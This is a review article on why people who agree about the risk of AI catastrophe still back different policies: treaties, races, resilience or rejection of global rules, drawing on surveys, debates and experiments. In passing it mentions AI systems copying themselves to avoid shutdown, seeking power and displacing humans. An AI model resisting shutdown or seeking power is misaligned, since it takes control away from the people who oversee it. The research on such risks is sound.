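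They also point out that a defence against one kind of AI risk can make another worse. If only a few organisations have powerful AI, governments can watch them more easily, which would help contain a superintelligence. But those organisations also gain power over everyone else, and a flaw in one widely used model can affect all its users. Making AI widely available reduces these problems but makes a superintelligence harder to contain.

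Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people misusing AI, so they favour resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could screen orders for synthetic genetic material and track dangerous substances to guard against biological attacks. They could also help schools, hospitals and power grids find and fix weaknesses to cyberattacks.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the alternative, "nonproliferation", which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning downloadable models. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and that enforcement would have to become harsher as AI became cheaper to build.

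*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the paper argues that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that restrictions would delay access by a few months at most. Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's treaty, think AI chips are such a bottleneck. People could disagree about this whatever their P(doom).

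Narayanan and Kapoor list transparency requirements, whistleblower protection and more international cooperation among the measures that would help however AI develops. A review on the legal site Jotwell notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and job losses. Someone could accept their whole argument and still support the Framework Convention.

They admit that resilience is difficult too. It would require many agencies to pass rules, spend money and share information, and the US federal government has done little of this so far.

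*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects their premise but concludes that their policies may be right for the opposite reason. It argues that because AI is not normal, a country must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

### Opposition to international rules

Accelerationists want AI to develop as fast as possible because they expect markets and new technology to do more good than regulators. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". In another essay that year, he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. If he is right on both points, international rules that slow AI would cause deaths without preventing a catastrophe.

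The Trump administration has made a related argument to other governments. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), who directs the White House's science and technology office, said that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI. He argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also thinks that centralised control makes tyranny more likely, and that governance should be local because countries have different needs.

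Kratsios offered poorer countries trade instead of global rules. They could buy American AI systems with financing from US agencies and a new World Bank fund, and American volunteers would help deploy them. He said buyers would own and control the systems. A country that accepted might get AI sooner than it would through the UN, but it would gain no vote on the rules that American companies follow.

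President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. That month, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the US would press other large economies not to create new oversight bodies. But the administration does not object to all cooperation. In June, a State Department official saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026), which also reported that the White House opposes global standards that Russia and China could help shape.

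CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* links the administration's position to scepticism about existential risk, which Kratsios has called an "ideological fixation". But neither he nor Trump has estimated how likely catastrophe is, and someone who thought it likely could support the same policy because they distrust the UN.

### Markets, borders and who writes the rules

People who doubt catastrophe disagree partly because some trust markets more than others do. Andreessen expects competition to make AI better for everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor trust companies to avoid unreliable products, but not to share the gains fairly, so they want governments to redistribute some of those gains. Supporters of rights-based rules can point to harms that competition is unlikely to correct. For example, when a hiring system wrongly rejects an applicant, the system's customer is the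 employer, who may never learn of the mistake.

People can agree that markets fail and still disagree about whether national law is enough. A country can fix a biased welfare system alone because the system harms people within that country, but its laws cannot protect its citizens from another country's autonomous weapons. In line with this, respondents in the seven-country experiment preferred international rules most strongly for warfare.

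Even people who want international rules may reject the body that would write them. The UN General Assembly gives every country one vote, so it appeals more to poorer countries than to powerful ones. The European Union accepted a treaty it had helped negotiate but objected to the UN resolution on AI. The US government would rather have no global standards than standards that China could influence.

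### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many people who want rules on present harms think that warnings of extinction get in the way. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 Nature editorial that said "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell has called AI destroying humanity "very unlikely and speculative" and said that focusing on it takes attention from what matters now. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, regretted taking part in a survey that asked about extinction. He says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that people use such vague ideas as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems.

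Swoboda and colleagues describe how the distraction might work. Talk of extinction could attract investment by making AI seem immensely powerful, and help technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation. It could also let companies steer discussion away from the harm their products already do. Politicians could end up writing laws for future AI instead of today's.

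They find little evidence for any of this. They think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that executives already had influence because of their wealth. Warning of extinction to avoid regulation would also be risky for a company, because frightened politicians might regulate more. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present harms such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

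Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's colleagues, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in defending warnings about extinction. Katja Grace, who helped run the survey that van Erven criticised, thinks different concerns about AI add up to a stronger case for caution.

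In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people to test whether such narratives draw attention away from present harms. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how great their impact would be.

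Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But the headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had seen.

One result did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, with 3,000 American and British participants, those who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of hypotheses they tested. In the third experiment, with 4,800 Americans, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.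 Because the larger experiment did not repeat the earlier result, a substantial distraction is less likely, but a small one remains possible.

The experiments also measured individual opinions just after people had read a few headlines. Parliaments have limited time and charities have limited money, so extinction could crowd out other subjects in those institutions even if voters cared about those subjects as much as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says the experiments leave this question open, and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Newsom's decisions are evidence against this crowding out, but they come from one state in one year.

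Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public campaigns, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found support for this view. If they are right, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Doing so would attract supporters who don't expect a catastrophe, which would make support for the campaign's policies an even poorer guide to how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is.

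## Are people who agree on the risk divided by forecasts, values or loyalties?

Two people who both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% can want opposite policies for at least three reasons. They may make different forecasts, for example about whether China would keep a treaty. They may make the same forecasts but have different values, so that only one of them would accept a Chinese victory to avoid extinction. Or they may have different loyalties or interests, for example if one of them works for an AI company or distrusts the UN.

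It matters which explanation is right, because evidence can settle disagreements about forecasts but not about values. Neither evidence nor bargaining will help much if people choose a policy first and find reasons for it afterwards. Researchers have studied forecasts the most, but they have mainly asked why people disagree about the risk. Their findings are only indirect evidence of why people who agree about the risk want different policies.

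### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show, between 2018 and 2026. They used language models to split each argument into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. Two people checked 200 arguments and had no reservations about 196.

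Guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one and found contradictions in 82% of the roughly 9,200 pairs. They then searched each pair for root disagreements, which are those that did not follow from another disagreement. The table compares each type's share of the root disagreements with the share expected if guests disagreed about each type of premise in proportion to how often they used it.

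| What the speakers disagreed about | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40% | 29% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 11% |
| Current facts | 19% | 39% |
| Values | 11% | 17% |

Differences over definitions made up the remaining 4% or so. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, whose risk estimates are at opposite extremes, show the typical pattern. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, with many good AIs available to counter a bad one, while Yampolskiy thinks that AI will keep modifying itself and that people will get no second chance.

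Values seemed to matter more when guests discussed AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes them, said they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute her measurements, but he doubted that a relationship with an AI could be as valuable as one with a person. Values made up 33% of disagreements on this topic, compared with an expected 26%, but the difference could be due to chance because guests reached only 98 conclusions about companionship. Causes were still the largest source of root disagreements, at 42%.

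One objection is that speakers often leave their values unsaid. Koçak and colleagues found that guests left out 42% of value premises, a higher share than for any other type of premise. The models can only infer what a speaker would probably have said.

A bigger limitation is that the study compared only optimists with pessimists. If two guests both expected catastrophe but one wanted a treaty and the other a race, both would count as pessimists, so the models would never compare them. Values may matter more in that kind of dispute. For example, Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but two of their four root disagreements are about values, including whether a change that helps people on average still calls for urgent government action. This is only one pair, and values made up just 7% of root disagreements in the debate about jobs. But it shows how values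 can divide people when they turn from predicting what will happen to discussing what governments should do.

### Two months of argument

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had people debate the risk to try to find out why they disagreed. In April and May 2023 they recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting competitions. All 22 estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

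Over eight weeks, participants read each other's arguments, debated online and talked in pairs by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The two groups seem to have understood each other, since both could summarise the other side's best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an earlier and larger tournament, in which four months of discussion did not materially move either side. This stubbornness is not limited to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents, and only about a third clearly reported that anyone had changed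 their beliefs.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to find "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair by only about 1.2 points. The most useful questions for the concerned group were mostly about alignment research, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power.

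Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people at almost all economically important mental work by 2100. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues counted extinction, a halved population or very low well-being as severe harm. The concerned group put the chance of such harm from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, close to the sceptics' 30%.

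These forecasts rested on broader assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics thought it usually changes slowly. The concerned group noted that the arrival of humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, the concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. No single test by 2030 could settle differences like these.

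Six of the concerned participants lowered their risk estimates, and three of the six cited how governments and the public were starting to respond to AI. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown had become more likely. These people's estimates changed with the policies they expected, rather than determining which policies they wanted.

### Tools and agents

Field's survey of 111 AI experts came closer to policy by asking when people should build AGI. It found two clusters of beliefs. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to want AGI soon. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop its own drives, and tended to want more caution.

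Experts who wanted AGI soon were much more likely to believe that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Their average agreement was 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted AGI. So a belief about how AI works predicted how soon experts wanted AGI.

But people who agree on when they want AGI can still prefer different policies. Someone who wants it "eventually, but not soon" could support a treaty to halt development, an agreement to pace it, or a national project with the power to order delays. The survey also had a response rate of about 10%, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers.

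Supporters of a halt and supporters of a race also justify their positions mostly with forecasts about whether developers can learn to control superintelligence in time and whether China would keep an agreement. If those are their real reasons, evidence could in principle bring them closer together.

### Which values might divide people?

People who agree on every forecast can still disagree about how bad a rival's dominance would be compared with extinction. As the earlier treaty example showed, that disagreement alone can lead one person to support a treaty and another to support a race. People can also disagree about how much future generations count, which affects how long a halt they would accept.

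Attitudes to large gambles could matter as much. Suppose superintelligence had a 5% chance of killing everyone and a 95% chance of making life three times as good. Someone who goes by the average outcome would build it, since the average is 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 times the value of life now. Someone who thinks nobody may impose more than a 1% risk of extinction on everyone else would refuse, however great the benefits. They would also refuse at 2% or 60%, so their exact estimate makes no difference once it exceeds 1%.

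One of the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study similarly thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. Another said that for sceptics "a 1% risk is a high risk". Rosenberg and colleagues had selected the sceptics for their low estimates, but these two would not necessarily want weaker rules than the concerned group.

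There is little evidence that the camps differ in their values. None of these studies compared how supporters of a treaty and supporters of a race weigh a rival's dominance, future generations or large gambles. Public statements suggest that some people do differ. Bessent talks as if nothing could be worse than defeat, while the physicist Arthur Compton preferred defeat to risking extinction.

But such statements often mix values with forecasts. Bessent may think defeat would be terrible because he expects China to treat Americans badly, or because he would hate to see the United States lose its independence however China behaved. Only the second reason is purely a matter of values. Barnett and Scher's assumption that a Chinese superintelligence would be about as bad as an American one depends on a forecast that neither government could control what it built, though it could be read as a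 moral judgement about the two governments.

### Countries, employers and peers

Nationality is linked to preferences about international rules. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, support for these rules also rose with support for international cooperation. But the link with nationality doesn't prove that patriotism is the cause. An American and a Brazilian who care equally about the whole world could give their governments different advice, because the United States might win an AI race and Brazil almost certainly would not.

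The influence of employers is hard to judge for a similar reason. In Field's survey, industry employees agreed most that others overstate catastrophic risks from AI, averaging 3.6 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for academics and 1.6 for safety researchers. Industry employees may play down the danger because their income depends on AI, but people who fear AI may also choose safety research over a job in industry. Self-interest also doesn't explain why industry employees agreed less than the other two groups that safety work often wastes time, though the survey included only about 18 of them.

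People also pay attention to what their peers think. For both groups that Rosenberg and colleagues studied, one of the most informative cruxes was whether the group's own members would change their minds by 2030. This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would treat a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of new evidence.

### Why fear hardly predicted support for rules in Germany

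*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) compares the effects of fear, politics and opinions about existing policy on that support. It uses a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany to build a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which answers help to predict which others. The model's estimate is that 90% of respondents wanted legal requirements for AI. The table shows how much of the variation in support for these requirements each answer accounts for by itself.

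| Answer | Share of variation in support |
|---|---|
| Whether the EU's planned AI rules are too strict, appropriate or not strict enough | 32.9% |
| Voting intention (left, right or other) | 13.4% |
| Whether they had recently come across AI in the media | 12.3% |
| Fear that AI will become uncontrollable | 0.4% |
| Whether they see AI as a risk, an opportunity or both | 0.0% |

Fear of uncontrollable AI accounted for 87.7% of the variation in what people thought of the EU's rules, and their opinion of the rules was the best predictor of support for legal requirements. Fear still seems irrelevant to support because it mostly moved people between thinking the rules appropriate and thinking them too weak, and both groups wanted legal requirements. Among respondents who strongly feared uncontrollable AI, 48% thought the rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed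 that AI would become uncontrollable. But 92% of people who thought the rules were appropriate wanted legal requirements, as did 93% of those who thought them too weak. Support was much lower, at 73%, only among people who thought the rules too strict.

Combining these figures gives support of about 91% among the most fearful respondents and 88% among the least fearful, assuming that fear affects support only through opinions of the EU's rules, as the network implies. Fear would have made a much larger difference to answers about how strict the rules should be.

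Cremaschi and colleagues also built separate networks for people who saw AI as a risk and people who saw it as an opportunity, with those who answered "both" included in each. Voting intention accounted for 21% of the variation in support for legal requirements among people who saw a risk, but had no direct link with support among people who saw an opportunity. So politics helped to predict support even among people who agreed that AI was a risk. They may have had very different risks in mind, though, and the survey question did not mention international rules.

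### When people dislike the remedy

Preferences can also shape risk estimates. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, argue that people sometimes deny a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. Campbell told Duke Today (2014) that the cure can be "more immediately threatening than the problem." In one experiment, according to IFLScience, 22% of Republicans accepted scientists' forecasts of global warming when the proposed remedy was taxes or regulation, compared with 55% when it was new technology from the free market.

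Conservatives are not the only people who become more sceptical about a problem when they dislike the solution. In another study, Campbell and Kay found that supporters of gun control did the same with a crime problem. Conservatives may just have more reason to do so on climate change, because the usual remedies involve government intervention, which, as Rode and Ditto (2021) point out, conflicts with a belief in small government.

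If solution aversion affects views on AI, someone who hates the idea of a global regulator might give a lower P(doom) for that reason. Kratsios, for example, rejects both global governance of AI and concern about existential risk, but either view could have led to the other.

Solution aversion doesn't directly explain why people with the same P(doom) disagree. If everyone who disliked treaties lowered their estimate, P(doom) would become a better predictor of support for treaties. But people who fear AI can choose between remedies. A conservative who dislikes international bodies can acknowledge the danger and support a race by American companies instead. Republicans in Campbell and Kay's experiment similarly accepted a problem more readily when the proposed remedy was one they liked. This could be one reason why people who fear AI support such different policies, but Campbell and Kay did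 not study AI, so this is a guess.

### A comparison with climate change

Belief in a danger can predict policy preferences much better than it seems to for AI. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, a study of 60 countries, found a correlation of 0.68 between people's beliefs about climate change and their support for nine climate policies, which means that beliefs accounted for about 46% of the variation in support. In the seven-country experiment, perceived AI risk accounted for about 1% of the variation in agreement that AI requires regulation. The true difference could be smaller, because the two studies used different questions and averaging answers about several policies tends to produce higher correlations.

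One likely reason for the difference is that the main climate policies all aim to reduce emissions. Hardly anyone who fears global warming wants their country to emit more than its rivals, but people who fear AI can still want their country to build it first.

The climate studies also have difficulty separating cause from effect. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) surveyed about 1,000 Americans on either a carbon tax or a cap-and-trade scheme, in which companies buy and sell permits to pollute. Belief in climate change strongly predicted support for the policy among Democrats, Republicans and independents. But Van Boven and colleagues warn that solution aversion, in which people come to doubt a problem because they oppose a policy to address it, could produce the same result.

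*Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians* (2026) cites earlier findings that support for a climate policy depends strongly on whether people think it will work and what they think it will cost them and poorer households. A voter who is sure that climate change is dangerous may still oppose a carbon tax they expect to fail. Similarly, someone worried about AI might oppose a treaty because they doubt that China would comply.

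### Does changing someone's estimate change the policy they want?

An experiment could separate cause from effect by changing people's risk estimates and checking whether their policy preferences also change. Kestin and Soares (2026) did the first part in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a short talk at Harvard arguing that superintelligence would cause extinction. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then raised objections with him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

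Of about 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could continue largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Most people did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The effect was largest among people who knew little about the subject, 60% of whom raised their estimate. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered theirs.

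The study has no comparison group, and people who chose to attend such a talk are not typical. Some may have felt expected to report more concern afterwards. Soares also had an interest in the result, since the event was based on his book.

Kestin and Soares did not ask which policy people wanted. Their closest question was whether people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Because 93% already agreed beforehand, agreement could rise only slightly, to 96%, but the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. The statement was also compatible with almost any policy. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it in 2023, and their companies kept building more powerful AI.

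Field tried to change experts' beliefs about AI with short readings, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The readings had no clear effect on those beliefs, so the study could not show how changing them would affect policy preferences.

A change in someone's risk estimate alone may often have little effect on the policy they prefer. In the earlier treaty example, someone nearly sure the treaty would fail still chose to race when the risk doubled. To change that person's mind, an advocate would have to talk about inspections and Chinese politics instead of the danger.
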